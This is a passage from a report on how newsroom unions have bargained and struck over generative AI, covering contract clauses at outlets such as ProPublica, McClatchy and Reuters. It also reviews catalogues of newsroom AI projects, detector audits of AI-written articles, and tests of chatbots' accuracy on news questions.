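| Layoff protection | Not replace staff with AI, or pay them more if it does | Layoffs for other reasons |

Few contracts contain all of these in their strongest form. The 60 union members at CBS News' streaming service ratified an agreement in April 2026 that requires notice of new generative AI systems, bargaining over their impact and a right to withhold bylines. It doesn't forbid AI layoffs, but anyone who loses their job to AI receives 1.5 times the standard severance, according to TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails*.

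CalMatters, a non-profit news site in California, agreed in 2025 to a stricter clause that bars it from replacing any employee with AI. Layoffs followed within days of the staff's vote to ratify, according to The NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*. Such a ban does not protect employees from layoffs caused by a lack of money, and it may be hard to prove whether AI or a lack of money caused a particular layoff.

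The clearest test of a notice clause so far was at Politico, the American political news site. Its contract required 60 days' notice of plans to use AI, followed by bargaining, according to the Morning Star, a left-wing British newspaper. The contract also required human oversight and respect for Politico's ethical standards. Managers nevertheless launched two AI products without telling the union, as its chair, Ariel Wittenberg, explained in the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. One wrote live summaries of events such as the 2024 Democratic convention, and the other produced policy reports for paying subscribers.

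In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products. The following May, Politico agreed to close the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *Newsletter*. The clause was effective, but the settlement came about 21 months after the convention. Under the contract, the company could presumably still introduce another AI tool if it gave notice, bargained and had someone check the output.

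### ProPublica

The union at ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, wanted rules on AI before managers introduced anything controversial. In the Columbia Journalism Review article *Fighting the Machine* (2026), Agnel Philip, a data reporter who chairs the union, described ProPublica as conservative with AI so far. The union represents about 150 journalists and business staff and had been negotiating its first contract since December 2023.

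The union asked ProPublica to promise not to replace jobs with AI and to give staff a say in how the newsroom used it. One proposal would have let members refuse to use an AI tool without being disciplined if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow them down or break the company's ethical guidelines. The union also wanted higher pay, more protection from layoffs for longer-serving staff, and a rule that managers could dismiss people only for "just cause", meaning a sufficient reason.

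Managers replied that it was too soon to know how AI would affect the work. ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, told the Associated Press that the company should not "freeze editorial decisions" in a multiyear agreement. The company offered larger severance packages in the "unlikely event" of AI-related layoffs and pointed out that it had never laid anyone off.

In March 2026, unionised staff at ProPublica authorised a strike, with 92% voting in favour on a turnout of 99% (The NewsGuild, *Unionized staff at ProPublica vote to strike*, 2026). ProPublica published an AI policy the same month. The company said the union's negotiators had seen the policy beforehand and "offered no meaningful edits". Mark Olalde, one of those negotiators, told Poynter (2026) that the union had no opportunity to bargain over it. On 6 April the union filed a charge with the National Labor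 Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, accusing the company of imposing the policy unilaterally. Two days later, staff walked out for 24 hours.

The two sides disagreed less about AI than the strike suggests. The policy promised that journalists would review any work done with AI and that readers would know about it. Scott reports in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI* that, according to Olalde, the union agreed with those principles but wanted them in the contract. Kirsten Berg, a reporter who picketed in Washington, trusted that ProPublica was not trying to replace reporters with AI. On these points, the dispute was mainly about whether managers could later change the rules without the union's agreement.

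ProPublica staff ratified a four-year contract on 31 July. According to The NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*, the company must maintain an AI policy that includes commitments to transparency and human involvement, and staff will have a say through an AI committee. Managers can revise the details of the policy but can't abolish it. Anyone laid off gets priority for job openings for 14 months. The union's published highlights don't include a ban on AI layoffs or the right to refuse a tool, so it probably had to give up both. They also don't mention what happened to the labour-board charge.

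### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy, an American chain with newspapers in about 30 markets, introduced a controversial tool called the Content Scaling Agent, which uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to turn reporters' articles into new ones. Editors can use it to make summaries, roundups, scripts for short videos and versions for particular audiences. The company started with a few newspapers early in 2026 and extended the tool to more in March, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*.

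McClatchy presents the tool as a way to save time and reach more readers. Eric Nelson, its vice president of local news, said it would help reporters find "new audiences, angles and entry points". That is a reasonable aim, since many people who would never finish a long investigation might read a short version. Reporters at several of the papers say the tool makes them lose time, because they have to check the rewritten articles for errors.

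But they object mainly to seeing their names on text they did not write. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee and vice chair of its union, interviews the families of people killed in traffic crashes. Lange told CJR that it was "revolting" to have to explain to the families that a chatbot might turn their story into five key takeaways.

A byline credits a reporter and shows readers who vouches for the article. Managers think of it as credit for the original reporting. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said at a training session that letting AI have the credit "hurts my heart", according to reporters who took part. But a reporter may deserve credit for the facts and be unable to vouch for a version they have never read.

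Vetter also said the company would use reporters' bylines on AI-generated versions wherever a union contract did not prevent it. The labels therefore differ between newspapers using the same tool. At the Miami Herald, where the contract gives reporters control over their bylines, the AI versions were labeled "based on original work by" the reporter. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, used "reporting by" and the reporter's name. At the Bee, the label names an editor or the newspaper's staff instead.

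A contract the Bee's reporters ratified in February lets them withhold their bylines in protest. On 27 March, 31 of the union's 35 members told managers they would do so for everything the tool produced. The executive editor, Chris Fusco, confirmed a few days later that the newspaper would respect their decision. The clause kept their names off the AI versions of their articles, but the newspaper still publishes those versions.

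Reporters at the Idaho Statesman feared that refusing to put their bylines on the AI versions would make them fall behind in page views, which their managers track. Unions at the Statesman, the Bee, the Herald and the Kansas City Star have filed grievances, as has the union for several McClatchy newspapers in Washington state. They argue that McClatchy broke contract provisions that required advance notice of major technological changes.

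The journalists at the Centre Daily Times had no contract to invoke. The AI versions first carried a generic byline, but in February the newspaper began to use reporters' names. In May, all seven reporters asked McClatchy to recognise a union. Control over their bylines was among their priorities. Kelly McBride, a media ethicist at Poynter, told Straight Arrow News (2026) that McClatchy had not given its writers enough say in decisions about AI. But she called unionising a "blunt instrument" that can backfire at a small newspaper. The way managers introduced the tool seems to have created organised opposition at the Centre Daily Times.

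### One word and a one-day strike

Unions at five McClatchy newspapers in Washington and Idaho began negotiating new contracts in mid-2025, before the Content Scaling Agent arrived. By January 2026, McClatchy had agreed not to use generative AI to interview sources or request public records. It had not agreed to rule out deepfakes or to put an AI ethics policy in the contract, according to CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

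The unions also wanted human direction and editorial review for any content that "is created" by generative AI. McClatchy crossed out the sentence and suggested inserting "substantially" before "created". That change would have let the company publish an article partly written by AI without a human check if it judged AI's share too small to count. By April, the two sides had a tentative deal that ruled out deepfakes and required human involvement when AI content relied "substantially" on a reporter's work, rather than when AI had "substantially" created the content.

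On 26 May, about 50 journalists at McClatchy-owned papers went on strike for a day. Some complained of "AI slop", but the main obstacle was pay, and the unions already had tentative agreements on AI, according to KNKX's *Journalists at McClatchy-owned papers in WA and Idaho go on daylong strike* (2026). McClatchy would not go above a minimum salary of $52,000 for current staff. Boyanton reported in *McClatchy union journalists at 4 WA newspapers strike over pay, AI use* that the unions had also filed a labour-board charge accusing the company of refusing to bargain and to provide information.

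The strikers connected AI with pay. Michael Lycklama, a sports reporter who chairs the Idaho union, complained that McClatchy spent millions of dollars a year on AI while telling staff that keeping up with inflation was not a company strategy. Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Statesman newsroom strikes against 'unfair wages,' 'AI slop'* (2026) reports that he also said the company had asked newsrooms for 20% more output and offered 2% more pay. Reporters might resent the company's spending on AI even if they find the tools useful.

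The journalists ratified a three-year contract with McClatchy at the end of June. The company may not use AI to replace them, cut their hours or impersonate them, and must tell readers when it publishes AI-generated content, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). It also can't force reporters to use AI or set mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026). These last two terms address concerns Danish journalists raised in interviews, where they complained about compulsory AI use and feared that employers would respond to it with higher targets. The unions won these AI terms but no increase in the minimum salary, which stayed at $52,000.

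### Seattle, Longview and Reuters

The Seattle Times and its union disagree about which jobs to protect from AI. The union proposed that AI should not lead to staff reductions, that readers should know about its use, and that staff should have the right to choose when and how the newsroom adopts it. The union said managers struck out all three proposals in the spring. By the autumn, the company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union said that copy editors, photographers and others remained unprotected, according to Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*.

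The roughly 60 people who picketed near the newspaper's offices on 30 September also demanded better pay. The union said the latest offer came to less than 2% a year for most workers, with inflation at 4.4% (Seattle Gay News, *Seattle Times employees picket for AI protections and fair wages*, 2026). The company told readers it did not want to replace journalists with AI (Pauli, *Seattle Times Journalists Picket Newsroom Over Low Pay*, 2026). The two sides had not reached a contract by the time of the picket.

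Readers care who writes the stories, so the promise about interviewing and writing is fairly easy for a newspaper to make. Staff who edit, design or illustrate may have more reason to worry, because the company could automate part of their work without breaking the promise.

The union at The Daily News, a much smaller newspaper in Longview, Washington, negotiated over AI with the paper's owner, Lee Enterprises. Lee was already using generative AI to reword articles and encouraging staff to use ChatGPT for ideas, headlines and summaries. It had also issued performance goals that required reporters to use approved AI tools. The union wanted reporters to control whether and how they used generative AI. It also wanted a ban on deepfakes and a guarantee that people would continue to do the reporting. Lee refused the ban and the guarantee, saying it needed flexibility to change its rules, according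 to Cascade Business News' *Lee Enterprises Seeks 'Flexibility' to Soften Stance Against Deepfakes*.

That article is a union press release, so it gives Lee's position only as the union describes it. Lee's refusal to ban deepfakes in a contract doesn't mean it intends to publish them. The performance goals are more revealing, because under them a reporter at the Daily News who doubted a tool's accuracy might have to use it anyway to get a good review. A reporter at a McClatchy newspaper in the same state can now decline. If both avoided the tool, a survey of their editors might record the same "resistance", although only the Daily News reporter would be disobeying an instruction.

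The next strike could be at Reuters. On 16 November its American union of nearly 300 media workers authorised one by 94% on a turnout of nearly 96%. Their contract expired in December 2025. According to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026), management rejected the union's proposals for human oversight of AI-generated content and compensation for staff who lose their jobs to AI. It also refused to share the revenue from licensing staff's work for AI. The union has filed five labour-board charges since bargaining began.

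About nine in ten union members at Reuters voted to authorise a strike. The vote lets the union's negotiators call one, but they had not done so when the result came out. A strike would be the first open-ended stoppage at Reuters since 1980, according to a Poynter report quoted by Culpepper (2026) in *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*. AI was only one of four complaints in the union's announcement, along with the size of pay rises, a merit-pay scheme and managers who do journalists' work. The union also wants a share of the money AI companies pay to use the agency's articles, which isn't really an objection to AI because it accepts that such licensing will happen.

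The protections against layoffs mostly cover job losses that have not happened yet. None of the union representatives who spoke to the Reuters Institute in 2026 knew of a member AI had replaced. Around two-thirds of the media managers in the institute's own survey said they had cut no jobs because of AI. Journalists might still want a clause before cuts begin, because afterwards they would have less to bargain with.

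### The argument over flexibility

Employers in these disputes repeatedly argue that they need flexibility, and the argument is a serious one. A contract signed today may last until 2030, while AI tools change within months, so a clause that looks sensible now could rule out a use that both sides would later want. Tony Winton, an official of the News Media Guild, which represents staff at the Associated Press, shares some of this frustration. He compared negotiating over AI to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

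Good rules are also hard to draft. Negotiators for the McClatchy unions worried that a ban on deepfakes might make it harder to publish a simulation of a flood or a reconstruction of a crime scene. They settled on banning images and recordings that a reasonable viewer could mistake for real ones. Clauses requiring human review raise a similar problem. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter has asked whether a chatbot's answers to readers can count as edited by a person. No editor could read each answer first, so a strict review clause might prevent a publisher from offering a chatbot. Some union members would welcome that, but it would hurt the company.

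The argument is weaker when a company already has the rule. The New York Times's editorial principles prohibit generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but its managers were reluctant to put that requirement in a contract, according to CJR. They were willing to promise that the company would not create digital replicas of reporters without their consent. In April, the newspaper said it favoured safeguards that left "flexibility to iterate as the technology evolves".

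A dispute in Ohio gives journalists a practical reason not to rely on company policy alone. USA Today Co., which owns the Akron Beacon Journal, added a chatbot called DeeperDive to the newspaper's website to summarize its coverage. The union says this breaks the company's rule that a person must be involved before it publishes computer-generated content. For 14 days from 28 October, union members withheld their bylines from stories that featured the chatbot to press the company to pause the tool and follow its policy, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026).

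The need for flexibility is a better argument against naming particular tools or tasks in a contract than against agreeing on how to make decisions. A committee or a requirement to give notice and bargain works for future software too. ProPublica's contract puts general commitments in writing and leaves room to change the details. It is too early to tell how well this works, because the contract is only four months old and the committee will matter only if managers listen to it.

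### Conditions on AI, and some vetoes

Most of these unions did not ask employers to stop using AI. Nobody in the Pacific Northwest negotiations pushed for a complete ban, and Olalde said ProPublica's staff wanted to use technology ethically and efficiently. The representatives the Reuters Institute interviewed broadly supported AI for transcription, translation and summaries of large datasets, which are much the same uses that journalists accept in surveys and interviews.

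Nicole Blanchard, an investigative reporter at the Idaho Statesman, is both a union steward and one of McClatchy's "AI champions", staff who try out AI tools and encourage colleagues to do the same. "I'm a terrible champion," Blanchard told CJR. Blanchard had used AI to list all the guests on a political podcast and was delighted with the result, but had found few other good uses for it.

Contract proposals show what members might settle for, but some would like more. Karlee Van De Venter, a union steward at the Tri-City Herald in Washington, said some colleagues would really like to ask McClatchy to give up generative AI completely but knew it would not happen. Picketers in Seattle carried signs reading "Honk If You Hate AI". *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a November interview in which NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss advised publishers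 not to "lean into the very unpopular thing".

A few proposals also come close to a veto. Staff at EdSource, a Californian education news site, wanted the newsroom to use generative AI only if both the union and management approved. The Longview union's demand would let an individual reporter refuse generative AI altogether. These objections go beyond one badly designed tool, though they still leave room for AI that the staff find acceptable.

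### Italy, Greece and the Philippines

Journalists' unions elsewhere have made similar demands in different ways. In Italy, the main journalists' union called two days of strikes because publishers refused to accept basic rules on AI. In Greece, the federation of journalists' unions introduced a code of ethics on AI in 2025 and is now in talks with managers and owners. Its president, Sotiris Triantafyllou, told the Reuters Institute that the owners agreed with the unions for now, and that AI had spread less in Greece than in northern Europe.

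The national journalists' union in the Philippines cannot negotiate contracts for individual newsrooms, and many newsrooms have no union of their own. One of the national union's directors, who is also a newsroom manager, said it could do little more than issue statements and recommend policies. Most newsrooms there promise to use AI responsibly but don't rule out replacing journalists with it. So a lack of strikes over AI in such a country would be poor evidence that its journalists are content.

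### Why so few leaders blamed union agreements

These disputes can't show how common any objection is among journalists. Most took place in unionized newsrooms in the United States and became public because the two sides disagreed, while quiet agreements over tools such as transcription software don't make the news. Many details come from union press releases, and McClatchy repeatedly declined to answer reporters' questions. Since AI came up alongside pay and job security, it is usually impossible to tell how many people would have gone on strike over AI alone.

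In the Future Newsrooms Study, only 7% of the leaders who answered the question about barriers named "union agreements or labour constraints". ProPublica's staff went on strike and the Bee's reporters withheld their bylines while the survey was still open, but only 19% of its respondents were from North America. Even among the NewsGuild's contracts, about four in five had no AI clause in February.

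Existing clauses seldom prevent a newsroom from adopting AI. McClatchy kept using its tool in Sacramento under a different label, and CBS can still introduce new systems after it notifies the union. Politico had to give up two products, but not AI in general. An editor working under one of these contracts could truthfully report that the contract was not a barrier to wider use, even after a long fight over its terms.

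Some leaders may also have classified union members' objections differently. When 31 of 35 reporters refuse to have their names on AI-written articles, their editor could call that a labour constraint, "cultural resistance or scepticism", or both.

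## Records of how newsrooms use AI

Most of the evidence so far is what people say about AI in surveys, interviews and contract talks. Some researchers have collected records of what newsrooms do, either by cataloguing AI projects or by using software to look for machine-written text in published articles. These records don't depend on a manager's impression of the staff, but they can include announced tools that hardly anyone uses and miss reporters who use chatbots every day without telling anyone.

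### A database of AI cases

Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant and former journalist from Ukraine, started collecting examples of AI use in the news media in January 2026. She was writing about how publishers should respond to AI and had noticed that she was arguing from anecdotes. In the finished article, which WAN-IFRA published on 1 April, Gorchinskaya (2026), in *Why your AI survival plan should start with a smile*, analysed 725 cases from 80 countries. She sorted them with a five-stage scale adapted from one that the drug company Moderna had used:

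| Stage | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Access | A team has a tool but does not regularly use it in production |
| 2. Adoption | A team or department uses the tool regularly |
| 3. Proficiency | The newsroom measures results and makes adjustments |
| 4. Ways of working | The newsroom has rebuilt its workflows around AI and changed people's roles |
| 5. Reorganising | AI has led to a new business model, structure or product |

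Gorchinskaya found that 71% of the projects were at the first two stages and called them "stuck". Most of the 725 cases automated a single repetitive action or helped a person with a task, "without strategic intent". The 71% is a share of projects, and one organisation can have several. The line under the article's headline wrongly gives it as a share of newsrooms.

The 71% also combines tools that staff use with tools that they don't. When a newspaper buys transcription software, the project is at stage 1 if reporters ignore the software and at stage 2 if the whole politics desk uses it every day. Reporters might ignore a tool because they resist AI or because the tool is bad, but daily use by a whole desk looks like acceptance.

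The collection became J·Index, a free public database, at the end of June. By September it held 3,326 cases going back to 2012, as the media journalist Ulrike Langer (2026) reported in *What 3,326 documented AI cases reveal about how little AI has changed*. They came from 142 countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption*.

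Gorchinskaya finds cases through her own research and through searches by an AI agent, which she directs at countries or types of tool where she has few examples. Since June an automated system has also checked about 20 trade publications and other industry sources. She reviews the results by hand and records 20 details of each case, such as the tool's function, who funded it and a link to the source.

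One reporter taking up a tool is enough to count as a case in the database. That is fine for a collection of examples, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret, because one reporter's chatbot counts as much as a system that a thousand people use. Gorchinskaya searches harder where examples are scarce. This makes the database more varied, but a country's share then partly reflects how thorough the search was there. The growth from 725 to 3,326 cases in five months doesn't measure growth in AI use. Since each case needs a source, the database misses journalists whose AI use nobody has written about.

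Only 35 cases, about 1%, had reached the top stage by September. Ulrike Langer says they come from organisations that have reorganised their business around AI. A few established companies have done this, including the Associated Press, which now has products for AI agents to consume. But most outlets at this stage are small start-ups that have used AI from the beginning, as Gorchinskaya explains in the La Nación interview *Katya Gorchinskaya*. Many have a single human founder, with software agents doing the work of reporters and editors. She rates their journalism between bad and dreadful. These outlets have hardly any staff to object, so they can't show how a traditional newsroom might overcome resistance.

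Gorchinskaya believes leadership and organisation determine success. She told the Argentine newspaper La Nación that the technology is already available and the challenge is to work out where it fits and help people use it. The Reuters Institute reports that she also considers a public service mindset important.

She has read more cases than almost anyone, so her opinion deserves some weight. But she advises media companies on strategy, so she has the same interest as FT Strategies in finding that they lack it. Her scale also partly builds in that conclusion. A project reaches stage 3 only if the newsroom measures its results, so projects without a plan will rank near the bottom almost by definition.

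### Building for the newsroom more than the business

Djordje Padejski, a journalism scholar at Arizona State University, compiled a smaller catalogue, the News + AI Field Report. It covers 160 projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. The university announced the report in October 2026 in Editor and Publisher's *After 3 years of AI in newsrooms, what has changed?*, which describes an industry focused more on efficiency than on transformation.

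The Cronkite School's summary, *A Field Report*, lists summarising, drafting, transcription, translation and workflow automation as the dominant uses. Fewer projects let reporters work at a scale that was previously impossible, such as by monitoring large numbers of public meetings. A few help the public with practical matters, including property taxes and evictions.

Padejski could include only projects that newsrooms had made public. Most came from large national outlets, well-funded digital publishers and some non-profits, which may also be the most likely to publicise their work. A catalogue of this kind mostly omits individual reporters' everyday use of ChatGPT and plans that newsrooms dropped before launch.

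That last omission affects one of the main findings. According to the Cronkite School, building AI tools has become so cheap that technical capacity no longer limits experimentation. But in the Future Newsrooms Study, the most common barrier was a lack of technical skills or AI expertise. Both could be true, because Padejski studied newsrooms that had managed to build something, so the catalogue would not include a newspaper where nobody had the skills to try.

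Padejski also interviewed people in newsrooms and found that they worried most about AI's threat to their business, including the loss of visitors to their sites, but had built least to counter it. Relatively few projects concerned revenue, subscriptions or fundraising. Werdmuller (2026), in *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms*, put the business-related share at 20%, or about 32 projects. More than half of these, including every fundraising project, came from newsrooms with grants from the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local news, and about 15 came from all other newsrooms.

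Werdmuller concludes that the funding clearly made a difference. It probably did, but newsrooms that already wanted to work on fundraising may have been more likely to apply, and non-profits have more use for fundraising tools than commercial newspapers do.

J·Index has a similar imbalance. Around 60% of its 3,326 cases concern editorial production, while 348, or about one in ten, involve commercial functions. Gorchinskaya's explanation is that journalists start by automating work they know, and language models are good with language. Anyone can ask a chatbot for ten headlines, but it takes time to work out how a chatbot could help sell subscriptions.

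Reluctant reporters are an unlikely cause of this gap, since they seldom run subscription campaigns or sell advertising. If their resistance were the main obstacle to AI, commercial departments would probably use it more than newsrooms do. The gap may also be less serious than it looks, because a publisher can respond to falling traffic by starting a newsletter, holding events or suing an AI company, none of which would appear in a list of AI projects.

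### AI text in published articles

Detectors are programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it, so they can find AI use that no newsroom has announced. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such audit of American newspapers. It used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025.

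Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others did not. Two co-authors work for Pangram's maker, so the error rate needs careful checking.

Pangram's maker reports that the detector wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles as AI-generated, while outside researchers found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody was using ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, but it flagged 17,059.

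The researchers ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and it agreed on only 78% of them. The researchers think the two programs treat mixed texts differently. Even if GPTZero was right every time, and the same proportion of all Pangram's flags were wrong, about 7% of all the articles studied would still contain AI text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) later found that Pangram classified 98.3% of news articles correctly and GPTZero 92.7%. Both fell to 60% on scientific abstracts, so a detector's accuracy on one kind of writing can't be assumed for another.

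Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged more than 15% at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and less than 1% at Hearst. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic. Pangram also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English, perhaps because bilingual outlets use AI to translate.

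*Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article as fully AI-generated if at least two of three detectors flagged it. The share of such articles among local news agencies rose tenfold after ChatGPT-style tools arrived. But a tenfold rise from a tiny share can still leave a small one, and some of the flagged items from broadcasters were weather forecasts and subscription advertisements that probably came from ordinary templates.

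These studies detect only AI-generated text in articles. If a reporter uses AI to transcribe an interview, search documents and suggest questions, but writes every word of the article, the detector should find nothing. This helps explain why Russell and colleagues found AI text from only 1,453 of 34,608 writers, about 4%, while more than half of British journalists say they use AI every week.

### Undisclosed use

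Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see how often newspapers tell readers about AI. Only seven articles disclosed AI use, so 96.5% did not. The researchers also report that 94% of the publishers did not disclose AI use, but that figure appears to count newspapers without a public policy allowing AI use. Twelve newspapers had such a policy, two publicly prohibited AI content and 186 had no public policy.

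A missing AI label doesn't always mean that a newsroom is deceiving readers. Some of the articles mixed human and AI text, and an editor might reasonably see no need to tell readers that AI had tidied up a paragraph. The detector can't distinguish this kind of editing from a reporter's use of AI to generate half the article.

Undisclosed use makes it harder to judge how much journalists resist AI. The British survey suggested that some journalists hide their AI use from colleagues, which can make a newsroom look more reluctant than it is. A ban on AI drafting gives them another reason to hide it. Leaders who answer surveys about AI use may also be unaware of much of it.

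A flagged article also doesn't prove that the reporter used AI willingly. A detector could count the McClatchy rewrites that carried reporters' names as AI use by the same reporters who were protesting against them. Advance Publications openly uses AI for weather stories, and 81% of them were flagged. That looks like a management decision, and the rate doesn't show what Advance's reporters think.

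Sometimes the person using AI is not on the newsroom's staff. Between June and September 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, while veteran columnists had almost no flagged pieces. Pangram has also detected an AI-written quotation in an article it otherwise classified as human-written.

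In August 2025, Business Insider removed two freelance essays that appeared to be AI-written. That December it began publishing AI-generated briefs under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk", with human editors overseeing them, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. The company had laid off a fifth of its workforce earlier in the year, and one employee told a union rally that people felt "very threatened" by the rollout.

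### Resistance, strategy, money or simple tools

The catalogues are least informative about resistance because they list what newsrooms adopted or built, so a tool that staff rejected before it came into use would normally not appear. The best evidence in these records comes from people who work alongside journalists. The Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, places AI specialists in American newsrooms. In the institute's *A front-row view of generative AI at news organizations*, one of them, Kevin Hoffman of the Philadelphia Inquirer, called journalists "the best user-testers of all time" because they were curious and knew how to break things. Another, Mark Chonofsky of Chicago Public Media, said people were used to software that suited a Silicon Valley start-up but not their own jobs. The programme has OpenAI's support and an interest in reporting success, but these accounts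 suggest that some reluctance comes from tools that don't suit journalists' work.

The evidence on money is better but mixed. Gorchinskaya sees well-funded organisations moving ahead with more projects while small independent outlets fall behind, but the American audit found far more AI text at smaller newspapers. Perhaps large publishers can afford to build specialised tools and still pay people to write, while a local paper with three reporters uses a cheap chatbot to fill its pages. If so, money affects what a newsroom uses AI for as well as how much, and a newspaper with few AI projects could still publish a lot of AI text.

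Limited use can also be deliberate. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares public documents from Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian. Reuters automates parts of its financial reporting for speed, whereas the BBC keeps to specific, low-risk tasks and requires human review. The researchers attribute the differences to each organisation's funding, values and mission. But official documents may not match practice. During a strike in December 2024, the Guardian's managers allegedly used generative AI to suggest headlines and describe photographs, although they dispute the details.

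Simple tools may be enough for many newsrooms. Ezra Eeman, who leads WAN-IFRA's work on AI, says that most adoption still involves simple tools, and that AI systems often add steps to a job. A local newspaper that uses AI to transcribe interviews and leaves the writing to reporters might have all the AI it needs. On Gorchinskaya's scale, it would be at stage 2, the same stage as a newspaper that wanted to do more but lacked a plan, money or willing staff.

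Usage logs could show which desks open a tool, what they use it for, and whether they return to it after the first week. Publishers have released very little data of this kind, apart from some figures from Bonnier. Gorchinskaya reports that Newsquest, a British regional publisher, raised output from four stories to 30 per reporter per day after training staff and building its own tool. At 30 stories, a reporter would have about 16 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. She doesn't say how many reporters this covers or what counts as a story, and an output figure can't show whether the reporters were glad to work this way.

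Even a detailed log would not show why people had stopped using a tool. Gorchinskaya describes a discussion among managers of exiled media in which one founder said of journalists and training that "they will resist, and they truly have no time". An editor could start to separate resistance from lack of time by giving reporters a few paid hours a week to learn the tool and seeing whether they used it more.

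## Accuracy tests and audience surveys

Many journalists worry that AI makes mistakes and that readers will trust the news less if newsrooms use it. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and a few companies have tested chatbots for mistakes by asking them questions about the news, and survey researchers have asked the public about news made with AI.

### The broadcasters' test

The best-known accuracy test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and the organisers didn't choose them for difficulty. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had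 produced them.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, usually because the assistant gave no source or cited one that didn't support its claim. Significant accuracy problems, meaning ones that could materially mislead a reader, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about a third.

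One seriously inaccurate answer in five is still far too many for a newspaper. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot's answer included the date he died. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, Perplexity changed a union leader's words and included other quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere.

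The error rate depended heavily on the question. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. News organisations spend much more of their time on questions like the earthquake one.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Their own employees also did the rating. To reduce the risk of bias, they hid the assistants' names and had a second person check every significant problem, but that person usually worked for the same broadcaster. In January 2026, the Polish readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a repeat of the test with similar results, according to Markowska (2026) in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza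 wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

### What newer models still get wrong

The broadcasters tested ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, models that both companies have since replaced several times. The assistants were already improving in 2025. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in six months, although the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that measure.

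Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a more recent test. The British fact-checking charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, and its staff marked the answers by hand. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. They answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions.

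Most of the weaknesses that Full Fact describes concern information that changes over time or differs between the four nations of the UK. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had taken over. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a figure for asylum seekers' weekly payments that was more than a year out of date. When Full Fact asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals, so its answer included the people who arrived on 1 August. An editor skimming the copy would be unlikely to catch that error because the number is nearly right.

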